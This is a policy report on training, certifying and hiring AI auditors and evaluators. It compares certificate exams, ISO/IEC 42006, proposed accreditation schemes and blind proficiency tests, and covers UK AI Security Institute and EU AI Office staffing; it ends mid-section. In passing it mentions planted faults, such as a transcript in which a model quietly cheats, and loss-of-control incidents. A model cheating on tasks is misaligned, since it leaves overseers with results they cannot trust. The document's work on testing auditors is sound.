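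The technical requirements in PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* are shallow. Candidates must explain the main concepts of AI and distinguish machine learning, deep learning and neural networks. Nothing in these requirements would help an auditor see that a model failed a task because it ran out of steps. The audit requirements go further, and candidates must decide which errors are material (large enough to matter to a reader of the report), how much assurance an audit should give, and what the legal consequences are if the client has broken rules. Many machine-learning researchers would struggle with those questions.

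The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, awards its AI governance certificate, the AIGP, to anyone who passes the exam and pays the fees. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. One of its sample questions asks when an AI system counts as explainable (when people can understand it). A harder one asks which three of five measures a company should track once a model is in use. The certificate suits a compliance officer or lawyer who has to set a company's rules for AI, and the IAPP doesn't market it as an auditor's qualification.

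IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2023) requires certificate holders to earn 20 continuing education credits every two years. At most seven of these can come from audits, red-teaming and other practical AI work combined. A holder can earn twelve by attending one long IAPP conference, or by spending twelve hours on podcasts and web conferences. Someone who attended the conference and listened to eight hours of podcasts could therefore renew without doing any practical AI work.

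ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors and related professions, has the strictest entry requirement. Its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate is open only to people who already hold a senior audit or accounting credential, according to *How to get AAIA certified*. ISACA at first accepted three such credentials. Its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* later announced six more, mostly from accountancy bodies outside the United States. Holders need ten hours of AI training a year to keep the certificate.

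The exam is also the most technical of the three. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists AI testing techniques, AI-specific threats and sampling methods among the subjects, but most of the 23 tasks it lists are about whether an organisation's policies, programmes and controls are adequate. Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 questions (ISACA exam guide, 2025), or 100 seconds each, which is too little time to read an agent's transcript.

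| | ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor (PECB) | AI Governance Professional (IAPP) | Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anyone may sit the exam; the title takes five years' work and 300 audit hours | None | An active audit or accounting credential from ISACA's list |
| Exam | 80 multiple-choice questions, 3 hours, 70% to pass | 100 multiple-choice questions, 3 hours | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2.5 hours |
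| Subjects | The standard; planning, conducting and closing an audit | Foundations of AI governance; laws and standards; governing development and use | AI operations (46%), governance and risk (33%), audit tools and techniques (21%) |
| Running a model test | No | No | No |
| Reanalysing the results of one | Not in the published outline | Not in the published outline | Not in the published outline; testing and sampling methods come closest |

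An examiner could test some reanalysis with multiple-choice questions, for example by printing a results table and ten short transcripts and asking which of four conclusions the evidence supports. About 30% of the questions in the IAPP's exam already come with case studies, so such questions would fit the format. They wouldn't show whether the candidate would have thought to ask for the transcripts.

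### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification bodies

A company that wants to show that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, which sends auditors. Since July 2025, these bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind (ISO, 2025). According to IEC (2025), meeting the extra requirements helps a body show that it is competent, consistent and reliable when it certifies organisations that provide, develop or use AI.

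The contents page of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) lists the extra requirements, starting with impartiality, conflicts of interest and liability. The section on staff follows, with general technical requirements, a procedure for determining which specific technical competence is necessary, and a clause on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria on the grounds that the market is new.

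It makes sense to make the certification body responsible for choosing competent auditors. An exam shows that someone knew the material on the day they took it, but the certification body knows the client, can choose people who understand that client's systems, and has to answer for its choice.

The standard only covers audits of management systems, though. An auditor working under it can check that a developer has a procedure for testing its models, that a named person is in charge of it, and that staff follow it. A developer can pass all three checks with tests that are too weak to find anything. Kalkar and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42006 as one of the standards that a scheme for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) could draw on. If the scheme adopted it unchanged, assessors would check how developers manage their testing without checking the quality of the tests.

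### Tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers. All auditors would start with a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methodology and ethics. They could then add endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would earn accreditation through their staff's credentials and the quality of their internal management. Governments might require accreditation of any auditor whose work they rely on when buying AI services.

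The endorsements are the most useful part of the proposal. A single general exam would have to be easy enough for both accountants and machine-learning researchers, so a pass would reveal little about either. With endorsements, a regulator could see when nobody on a team of five can test for hacking ability.

People without accreditation could still take part in a limited role, such as technical analysis. This would let newcomers learn on real audits while an accredited lead auditor takes responsibility for the result. The paper also suggests recruiting academics, including doctoral students, who already have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income. Similarly, if long cooling-off periods would leave too few experts, the paper suggests letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit.

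A lead auditor might then sign off on an audit that a subcontractor did entirely. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this risk but notes that it exists under any conflict-of-interest rule. It suggests that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to check the work, but she can only check what she understands. The foundational tier would therefore have to teach her enough about models to question her specialists, but the proposal lists that tier's subjects without specifying how deeply to cover them.

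To enforce all this, the paper proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits of American public companies. Government would approve the body's standards, and the body could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. Its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A cheaper check, which funders could pay for before such a body exists, is to measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This works even where nobody knows the right answer. But auditors with the same training may agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement is weaker evidence than a good score on cases with known faults.

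Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI. The paper says that authorship doesn't imply an organisation's endorsement, but some of these organisations would presumably apply for the accreditation it recommends. To limit insiders' influence, it proposes that people from outside both the AI and auditing industries have significant representation on the oversight body's board.

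### A professional credential with hidden tests

Kalkar and colleagues propose a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional" and suggest the IAPP's AI governance certificate as a model. Copying that exam would do little to close the technical gap. More importantly, they propose adding proficiency tests, in which experienced evaluators show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret results, and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

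Under the scheme, an accrediting body would check the certification body, which would certify evaluators. An IVO would need staff with current certificates to keep its designation, and the fund that pays for assessments would accept only work done by certified evaluators. Specialised certificates could cover particular sectors or regions. Proficiency test providers would have to meet ISO/IEC 17043, a standard for their competence and impartiality.

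Evaluators would also have to renew the credential periodically. Kalkar and colleagues point to another IAPP certificate, for privacy professionals, which lasts two years. They report that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases, so a company would release about a dozen models before a two-year certificate expired. They leave open how often requirements should change. A short annual test on what has changed might work better than a full exam every two years.

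Kalkar and colleagues would hide the tests in evaluators' routine work where possible. Evaluators who know they are being tested can check everything twice and take longer than usual. A hidden test, usually called a blind test, shows how they normally work.

The idea comes from forensic science, where laboratories use proficiency tests to measure how well their staff carry out analytic tasks. The field also had to develop safeguards against bias, because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from it. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic guidance and reviews on these points, but they give no figures on how scores in blind tests compare with scores in announced ones, or on how often staff recognise the planted case. The forensic precedent is therefore a good reason to try blind tests on AI evaluators, but it doesn't show how large a difference to expect.

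Blind tests would also be harder to arrange for AI. A laboratory handles many separate items, so a fake one can look like the rest, but an AI assessor may spend months with a single developer and would soon notice an invented company. The tester would have to plant something smaller, for example by removing two runs from a copy of the log or adding one transcript in which the model quietly cheats. The developer would have to consent, and someone outside the assessment team would have to track the planted faults and remove them before they reached a report about a real company.

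### How much a score proves

Trainers already use models with planted faults for practice, and an examiner could grade candidates on new models of this kind. Suppose a candidate finds 8 of the 10 faults in an exam. Her score is 80%, but the exam is meant to estimate her detection rate, which is the share of faults she would find over a very large number of similar cases.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of p that fits her score. At its lower end, she would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 8 or more faults. At its upper end, she would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 8 or fewer. If X is the number of faults she finds, and each is an independent attempt, then

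P(X ≥ 8) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.44

P(X ≤ 8) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.97

A candidate who finds 8 of 10 faults in a test could be someone who misses more than half of all faults or someone who misses almost none. A candidate who finds 80 of 100 has the same score, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of faults they would find is about 71% to 87%. With ten times as many faults, the interval is about a third as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of faults.

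A short exam does not reliably separate strong candidates from weak ones. If an exam contains 10 faults and the pass mark is 8, a candidate who finds 80% of faults on average will fail about 32% of the time, and one who finds 60% will pass about 17% of the time. With 50 faults and a pass mark of 35, the stronger candidate fails only about 3% of the time and the weaker one passes about 10% of the time.

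Ranking people is harder still. On a ten-fault exam, the candidate with the 60% rate matches or beats the one with the 80% rate about 22% of the time. Smaller differences need enormous exams. To have an 80% chance of telling an 80% assessor from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level, an examiner needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 faults for each of them.

AuditBench has 56 models. Giving two assessors the same faults to find makes comparing them somewhat fairer, since neither can get an easier set by luck. But if an agency published a ranking of assessors based on a one-day exam, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

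Detection is also only half of the job. An assessor who reports a fault in every model she sees will find 10 out of 10. Suppose that Anna and Ben each examine 10 faulty models and 40 clean ones. Anna finds 8 of the faults and wrongly reports 1 clean model. Ben finds 9 and wrongly reports 12. Ben wins on detection, but more than half of his 21 reports are wrong, and a developer would have to investigate all of them. A simple combined score subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

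Anna: 8/10 − 1/40 = 0.775

Ben: 9/10 − 12/40 = 0.60

A candidate who reports every model scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who reports none also scores 0. Missed faults and false alarms count equally. If a missed fault could lead to a catastrophe, the examiner may want to give it more weight, and she should announce the weights before the exam.

The exam also needs many clean cases. To show that her false-alarm rate is under 5%, a candidate must review 59 of them without a single false alarm, by the same arithmetic as for a model's failed runs. Adding 50 faulty cases brings the total to 109, which would take more than 54 hours at half an hour each.

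Nobody will sit an exam of that length, so the examiner has to use smaller cases or collect results over time. Smaller cases, such as a single transcript or a page of a log, allow many more questions in a day, but they don't test whether an assessor can decide where to look. To collect results over time, the examiner can use hidden tests. One planted fault a month would give 24 over a two-year term, and an assessor who found 19 of them would have an interval of about 58% to 93%. That is too wide to rank assessors but narrow enough to identify someone who misses most faults.

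### Whether to certify people now

The best argument for certifying people early is that there is otherwise no standard, since the new state laws don't define competence. Even a modest exam would set a minimum standard. It would also help buyers tell good assessors from bad ones. When they can't, cheap and lenient assessors have an advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that accreditation gives people a reason to invest in skills, since they can expect recognition for them, and that the programme can raise its requirements over time.

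A certificate also binds its holders to a code of ethics. PECB's code obliges them to disclose business interests that might affect their judgment and to accept only work for which they are qualified. ISACA also requires holders to follow a professional code. Kalkar and colleagues want training for AI evaluators to develop such norms too, and to go further by explicitly requiring neutrality. They accept that evaluators will have views about AI, but want them to keep those views from deciding the result in advance. Neutrality is hard to test in an exam, but a code gives an employer or certification body grounds to act when someone breaks it, and writing one doesn't require solving any scientific problems first.

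One argument against certifying AI auditors early is that a certificate in an unproven method may do harm by making the method's results look more reliable than they are. An evaluator can apply a test perfectly and still draw a worthless conclusion if the test doesn't measure what people think it measures. Kalkar and colleagues note that other fields check their methods separately from the skill of the people using them. Forensic scientists review the evidence behind an examination method, and American nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. Much of AI evaluation hasn't yet been checked in this way.

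Kalkar and colleagues also fear that evaluation will turn into a checklist, since it could become a lucrative business and checklists are cheap to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same worry and explains it with Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to hit a target work towards it and neglect its purpose. The paper adds that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. The exams on sale today are fairly easy to pass. A consultancy could put fifty employees through the IAPP's exam in a month or two and advertise a team of certified AI governance professionals, even if none of them could run an evaluation.

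Entry requirements can also keep out skilled evaluators. An experienced model evaluator with a doctorate in machine learning cannot get ISACA's certificate without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant, whereas an accountant with an IT audit role can take the exam straight away. A regulator that made this certificate compulsory would exclude many of the people who are hardest to find. Fees are a smaller barrier, since they may deter a student but not a company. PECB charges people who skip its course $1,000 for the exam and $500 for the application, and the IAPP charges non-members $799.

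Kalkar and colleagues answer most of these objections by phasing in the requirements. At first, the body that designates IVOs would check technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field, and documented quality management. It would require validated methods only as they become available, and until then assessors would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Small organisations would face lighter paperwork, and specialists could join a consortium in which one lead organisation is accountable. Each designation would cover a defined kind of work, so an organisation designated to assess AI tutors in schools could not assess hacking ability under the same designation.

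After designating an IVO, the oversight body would review some of its assessments at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its designation after repeated failures. Reviewing finished work would catch some assessors who pass exams easily but do careless assessments.

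Even with staging, an easy first exam could become permanent. Once several thousand people hold a certificate, they have good reason to oppose a harder exam, and the organisation that sells the certificate has little reason to upset them. An expiry date reduces this risk. If the first certificates last two years and renewal requires passing the current test, early holders will have to take the harder exam too, provided the certification body announces this rule before it sells the first certificate.

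## How the UK AI Security Institute hires and borrows specialists

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has hired its model evaluators by testing candidates itself, so it has less need for certificates. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, it had grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 models. It grew this fast by adding large allowances to civil service salaries and agreeing an exception to the normal recruitment rules, and it seems to have borrowed very few people from other organisations.

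### The exception to open competition

By law, British departments must appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of these appointments, allows ten exceptions. The institute mainly used the exception for temporary appointments, which lets a department fill a short-term or urgent post without a competition, usually for up to two years.

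Departments can mostly apply this exception themselves, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* says they need approval beforehand for senior posts, roughly director level and above, and for any post with a salary at that level. Some of the institute's engineers earn enough to fall under this rule, even though they don't run directorates.

According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The institute had to set up quickly and couldn't find the skills elsewhere in government. The two bodies agreed to pilot "class approvals", in which the Commission grants a department a set number of exceptions before the department has chosen the people.

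With the approvals, the institute no longer had to hold an open competition or seek permission for each well-paid hire. They covered only certain types of role, and every candidate still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission monitored it and later raised the number of approvals. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations. However, the Commission is describing the success of its own scheme, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of these recruits with people hired through open competition.

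The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people at the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments, with dates from April to October 2025. Seven were software or research engineers, or managed them, and the others included the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer.

That list leaves out lower-paid posts and anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request adds five technical staff whom the institute appointed by exception at more junior grades between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Together, the two lists show at least 20 appointments, with recorded dates spanning well under a year. The institute doesn't seem to have published a total, but DSIT's *Response* (2024) to another request confirms that many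 of the department's recent exceptions were for the institute's technical staff.

Appointments can sometimes run past the two-year limit. The Civil Service Commission (2025) received 49 requests in 2024–25 to extend appointments at the higher pay level, most of them secondments, and refused only two outright. Departments can also make a temporary employee permanent if the Commission approves a fair, merit-based process. The institute has also kept recruiting through fair and open competition. Its advertisement *Research Scientist, AISI*, reposted by a public-sector jobs site, offers posts on this basis at up to £135,000.

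### Secondments

None of the institute's 15 appointments on the Civil Service Commission's list was a secondment. Other parts of government use secondments heavily, and secondments made up 227 of the 461 exception requests the Commission considered in 2024–25. The same list includes 12 lawyers whom the Competition and Markets Authority borrowed for five to eight months each, under a programme for lawyers from private firms.

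The institute did once advertise something similar. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute sought an engineer to build the software its researchers use for tests. The advertisement listed the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", loan or secondment, for 12 to 24 months. There is a copy on Jobijoba, a job-search site, but no official copy seems to remain online.

The advertisement's loan and secondment terms were much narrower than its heading suggests. The loan was for existing civil servants, and the secondment was for staff of certain accredited public bodies. Candidates from other employers might be seconded only if they didn't meet the nationality rules. The advertisement therefore gave AI developers little opportunity to lend their engineers.

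Official pages confirm that the institute can take people on secondment. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* states that benefits may differ for them, but doesn't identify who has come, from where, or on what terms. DSIT listed one AI policy manager on secondment in summer 2024, but didn't say whether the post was at the institute.

The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) describes an unnamed department that borrowed a systems engineer who knew about sandboxing and running untrusted code, because it couldn't match industry salaries. The department sounds very much like the institute, but that is a guess.

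Even less is published about secondments out of the institute. There appears to be no public account of an employee going to a developer, a regulator or an audit office, so outsiders cannot judge what the institute would learn from such a secondment. The institute does test models jointly with its counterparts abroad, which is different from lending them an employee for a year.

Conflicts of interest may explain why AI developers don't appear among the organisations that lend staff to the institute. An engineer on secondment from OpenAI would still be its employee while the institute tested OpenAI's models, and she would return knowing how the institute's unpublished tests work. OpenAI might also keep paying her salary, as home employers sometimes do. The conflict would be smaller if she joined as a temporary civil servant, because she would have left her old job.

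Secondments between public bodies would avoid most of this. The Commission's annual report describes one set up explicitly for training, which lets Australian personnel spend up to five years in Britain's Defence Nuclear Enterprise learning to build and maintain nuclear-powered submarines. An audit office could ask to place two auditors in the institute's testing teams for six months. The auditors would see how evaluators deal with crashed tools and ambiguous transcripts, and the institute would get people who know how to check whether a set of records is complete.

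### Pay and staff numbers

The institute pays technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". Employees can spend the allowance as they like, but the institute pays pension contributions only on the salary. The table gives the 2026 pay scale from the institute's *Expression of Interest*, a call for researchers to work on controlling AI agents.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
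|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of the total. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97% of the base salary, adds about £21,600. This scale is outside the usual government pay framework for digital and data jobs because, the institute argues, the work needs deeper expertise in frontier AI.

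Pay at the bottom of level 4 was also £85,000 in the August 2024 advertisement. The base salary has since risen by nearly £5,000 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit at that level gets a better pension but the same pay before tax as two years earlier. Prices have risen since then, and competition for these specialists has not eased.

The institute's pay is hard to compare reliably with developers' pay, partly because developers often pay in shares of uncertain value. The unnamed department's difficulty in matching industry salaries is consistent with a gap, but doesn't show its size. Some people accept less money for other reasons. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, features a 25-year-old American who leads a team attacking models' safeguards and chose the institute over a technology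 job in San Francisco. The institute also offers access to models before their release, which few employers besides the developers can match.

The New York Times report puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, which is probably the technical staff alone, while the institute's spring 2026 advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* gives around 250 in total. The institute doesn't seem to publish the share who came from AI developers. Its advertisements mention senior researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its *About* page describes technical staff from industry, universities and nonprofits, but neither gives a number.

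The *About* page puts annual funding at £66 million. That is £264,000 (about $350,000) for each of 250 people, compared with the roughly $460,000 per person that AVERI was seeking. The British figure may leave out some of the computing power, since the institute has priority access to government supercomputers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026.

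CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, has far less money, even though it may have to license assessors for the whole country. Its 2026 funding is about $10 million, according to the New York Times report, which would pay for only about 28 people at the British cost per head. Temporary assignments from universities or other agencies could help CAISI add staff within that budget, especially if the home employers kept paying the salaries. However, CAISI doesn't seem to have published how many of its staff are on temporary assignments, how long they stay or who pays them, so it offers no usable evidence on whether borrowing works better than hiring.

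### Hiring tests and work with specialists

Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Two to four further interviews follow, including one with the institute's leaders. The 2024 advertisement described a more demanding process, with a coding test due within 72 hours, a separate take-home exercise, and up to four interviews, one of which reviewed the exercise.

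These tests are much closer to the job than the multiple-choice exams for AI auditors. An interviewer going through the exercise with a candidate can ask why she discarded a result or what she would try next. The institute hasn't published its pass marks or any check of whether high scorers become good evaluators. It also hasn't said whether it manages to hire anyone within a week, as its recruits are used to, which would be difficult with this many stages.

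The AI Security Institute adapts its take-home exercise to the applicant's specialism. Its job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, is for someone with a doctorate in a field such as virology, or equivalent experience. Applicants don't have to be machine-learning researchers, but they must know enough about frontier AI to discuss how to test a model and what would count as good evidence. The exercise tests their judgment in their own subject, and one of the institute's subject experts then discusses it with them.

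A virologist at the institute would work on a team with machine-learning engineers, software engineers, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists. She would design tests, write scoring rules and judge whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or only plausible. If an engineer's program puts 2,000 questions about growing a virus to a model, the engineer can check that the program recorded every answer and that the model didn't run out of steps. But without the virologist, the engineer couldn't tell whether a fluent answer leaves out the one step that makes the procedure work, and might report a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have.

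The computing work is similarly divided among research scientists, who develop the questions and methods; research engineers, who build prototypes; and software engineers, who keep the infrastructure running. In January 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that it would place research engineers in every research team. The institute relies on other public bodies for some specialist knowledge. In a 2025 letter, DSIT described close work with defence scientists on AI's possible military uses in science, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, whose expertise the institute draws on.

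Pairing people like this gets a team working quickly, because neither specialist has to learn the other's profession first. It also requires both to work nearly full time. The virologist must work at least nine days a fortnight, with three days a week in the London office. An audit office that hired a machine-learning consultant for two days a month would get advice, but its auditors would have nobody to ask about a strange result between visits.

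The institute seems to have published much less about training than about selection. Staff get five days a year for learning, an annual stipend and money for conferences. Research scientists mentor junior colleagues. Managers run mandatory 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues at every level comment on a person's work, and hold panels to compare performance ratings across teams. The institute has published no induction syllabus and no standard that a new evaluator must meet before working alone. These arrangements may be enough for people who arrive with strong research experience, but another agency couldn't use them to train an accountant as an evaluator.

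The institute also teaches other civil servants. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that training he developed with a colleague had reached more than 400 of them. The programmes he describes aim to give participants a basic understanding of what frontier models can do. That would help an official read a test report, but not rerun the test. Neither Wallich nor the institute appears to have published results on what participants learned.

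### Turnover and conflicts of interest

The method that brings people in quickly can also lose them quickly. To keep 100 technical staff, the institute needs to hire 50 people a year if they stay for two years on average, and 25 if they stay for four. It doesn't seem to publish its turnover, but if the 15 appointments from 2025 began around their listed dates and aren't extended, they will all end between roughly April and October 2027.

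The institute's leadership has changed. Earlier in 2026 the *About* page listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. The careers page now lists Irving as the former chief scientist. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took a post advising the government's AI Taskforce on security. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It's hard to know how much this affects the testing teams, but an organisation with around 100 technical staff has few people who could replace a chief scientist.

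The new government also decided in 2026 to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or three generations of frontier models.

Wallich thinks other civil service rules also make it harder to find and keep specialists, such as rigid promotion structures and hiring practices like hiding applicants' names, which can make unusual technical talent harder to recognise. Security clearance is another obstacle. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but the highest level of vetting usually requires ten years of residence in Britain. An engineer who moves from San Francisco for the job may be unable to discuss some findings with colleagues who have that clearance. The virologist's post requires this clearance, so the people who most need to work together may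 not have access to the same information.

Some of the institute's staff have ties to the developers whose models it tests. Leung, for example, led a governance team at OpenAI before joining. No public evidence suggests that such ties have made a test less rigorous, and the New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. But readers of the institute's reports can't easily tell whether staff who hold OpenAI shares are allowed to test OpenAI models.

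Most of the published rules apply to the whole civil service. Departments must run background checks before appointing anyone by exception, and a code requires every appointee to be honest, objective and impartial. The Commission's 2024 review found that some departments make appointees declare real or apparent conflicts of interest to their director and agree on how to deal with them. It recommended that every department consider conflicts thoroughly on its approval forms. Kalkar and colleagues propose going further and barring shareholders from assessments, but the institute doesn't seem to have published such a rule.

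Future jobs may create a bigger conflict of interest than past ones. An evaluator on a two-year contract will soon need another employer, and the companies whose models she tests are among the most likely to want her. When civil servants leave, the government can attach conditions to their next job under its business appointment rules. DSIT published such conditions for the government's departing chief technology officer in 2025, but he didn't work at the institute, and his case shows little about how the rules apply to a research engineer. The institute could publish its rules on shares, recusal and job offers from developers without naming any of its staff.

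## How European regulators train staff to supervise AI

The UK institute could hire people who already knew how to test models, but national regulators in the EU mostly start with lawyers and inspectors, who have to learn about AI while they supervise it. The EU's AI Act sets a high standard for what these authorities must know. It also provides for help from a scientific panel and from testing centres. The panel now exists, but the centres don't seem to exist.

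### What the AI Act requires

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. The European Commission's *Article 70*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, requires these authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing". Staff must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws.

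Hardly anyone knows all of this, so covering the list takes a team. But the article doesn't set a minimum number of staff, a required qualification or hours of training. Member states review their needs every year. Every two years they report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on their authorities' money and staff, including their own assessment of whether these are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027.

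The European Commission wrote to member states to ask how each notifying authority had enough competent staff, including experts in information technology, AI and law. An authority could answer truthfully by listing its staff's degrees, without showing that any of them can recognise a weak test.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that a week before the August 2025 deadline, not all EU countries had formally named their authorities. The draft plans mostly divided market surveillance among several regulators. This makes sense because a medical-device inspector, for example, already knows medical devices, but each regulator then needs somebody who understands AI.

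The job of supervising the most capable models belongs to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and not to national authorities. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. A national inspector is therefore more likely to examine a recruitment tool built on another company's model than the model itself.

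### The scientific panel and the testing centres

The panel can have up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of all 60 to two-year terms on 1 June 2026. The Commission says most work in academia. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models.

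*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how national authorities can ask the panel for help. The authority has to state its purpose and explain why the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, taking into account how busy the panel is. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. The authority may have to pay their fees at the Commission's rate, according to the amended Article 69 as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu.

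The same regulation bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. It is less clear about members whose employer has such a contract. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which now has an agreement with OpenAI. Members must update their public declarations of interest when their circumstances change, and the Commission considers conflicts before assigning a task.

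The testing centres are at a much earlier stage. The European Commission's *Article 84* obliges the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would also give authorities independent technical advice. EuroAccess, a site that lists EU grants, describes a pilot call under which such centres would test products on request and work only for public authorities. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the pilot was supposed to produce tested procedures and tools, and training material for market surveillance staff. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated a centre yet, and it's unclear whether the pilot produced the training material.

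### Who works at the AI Office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, shortly before it gained its full powers in August. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

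Her answer shows that the AI Office has at least 20 or so technical staff, but not how many of them can run an evaluation. A cybersecurity specialist, for example, may never have tested a language model. She also gave no number for lawyers. EUbusiness lists technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the staff, but gives no numbers.

The European Commission's AI Office plans to add about 40 people during 2027 if the budget allows. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but not the number of each. The technical roles include evaluation and red-teaming, AI security, and auditing AI systems against regulatory requirements. All four groups would work on enforcement, with technology specialists and legal officers on the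 same case teams.

The EU AI Office may find it difficult to recruit technical staff. Recruits must be EU citizens and move to Brussels, and their first contract lasts one year, extendable to a total of six. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes slow hiring to the citizenship rule, pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and a lack of European technical AI experts. The selection process is also less practical than the UK institute's. Promising candidates may take general multiple-choice tests and have an interview, but the Commission's call doesn't mention a take-home exercise.

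The AI Office also buys expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of them for specific risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. At the cost per head AVERI was budgeting, this would pay for a little over 20 people for one year. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that FAR.AI, a research group, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will supply descriptions of how an attacker might use a model, benchmarks, and assessments of frontier models.

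Such contracts could also train the office's own staff. According to AuftragSelect, a site that tracks public tenders, contractors must hold several workshops with the AI Office to work out the risks and set thresholds, and must build tests that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tests private prevents developers from training their models on the questions. AI Office staff who help design a test will learn how it works and where it is weak. Without that knowledge, they will depend on the contractor whenever a result looks odd.

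### Secondment from a national authority

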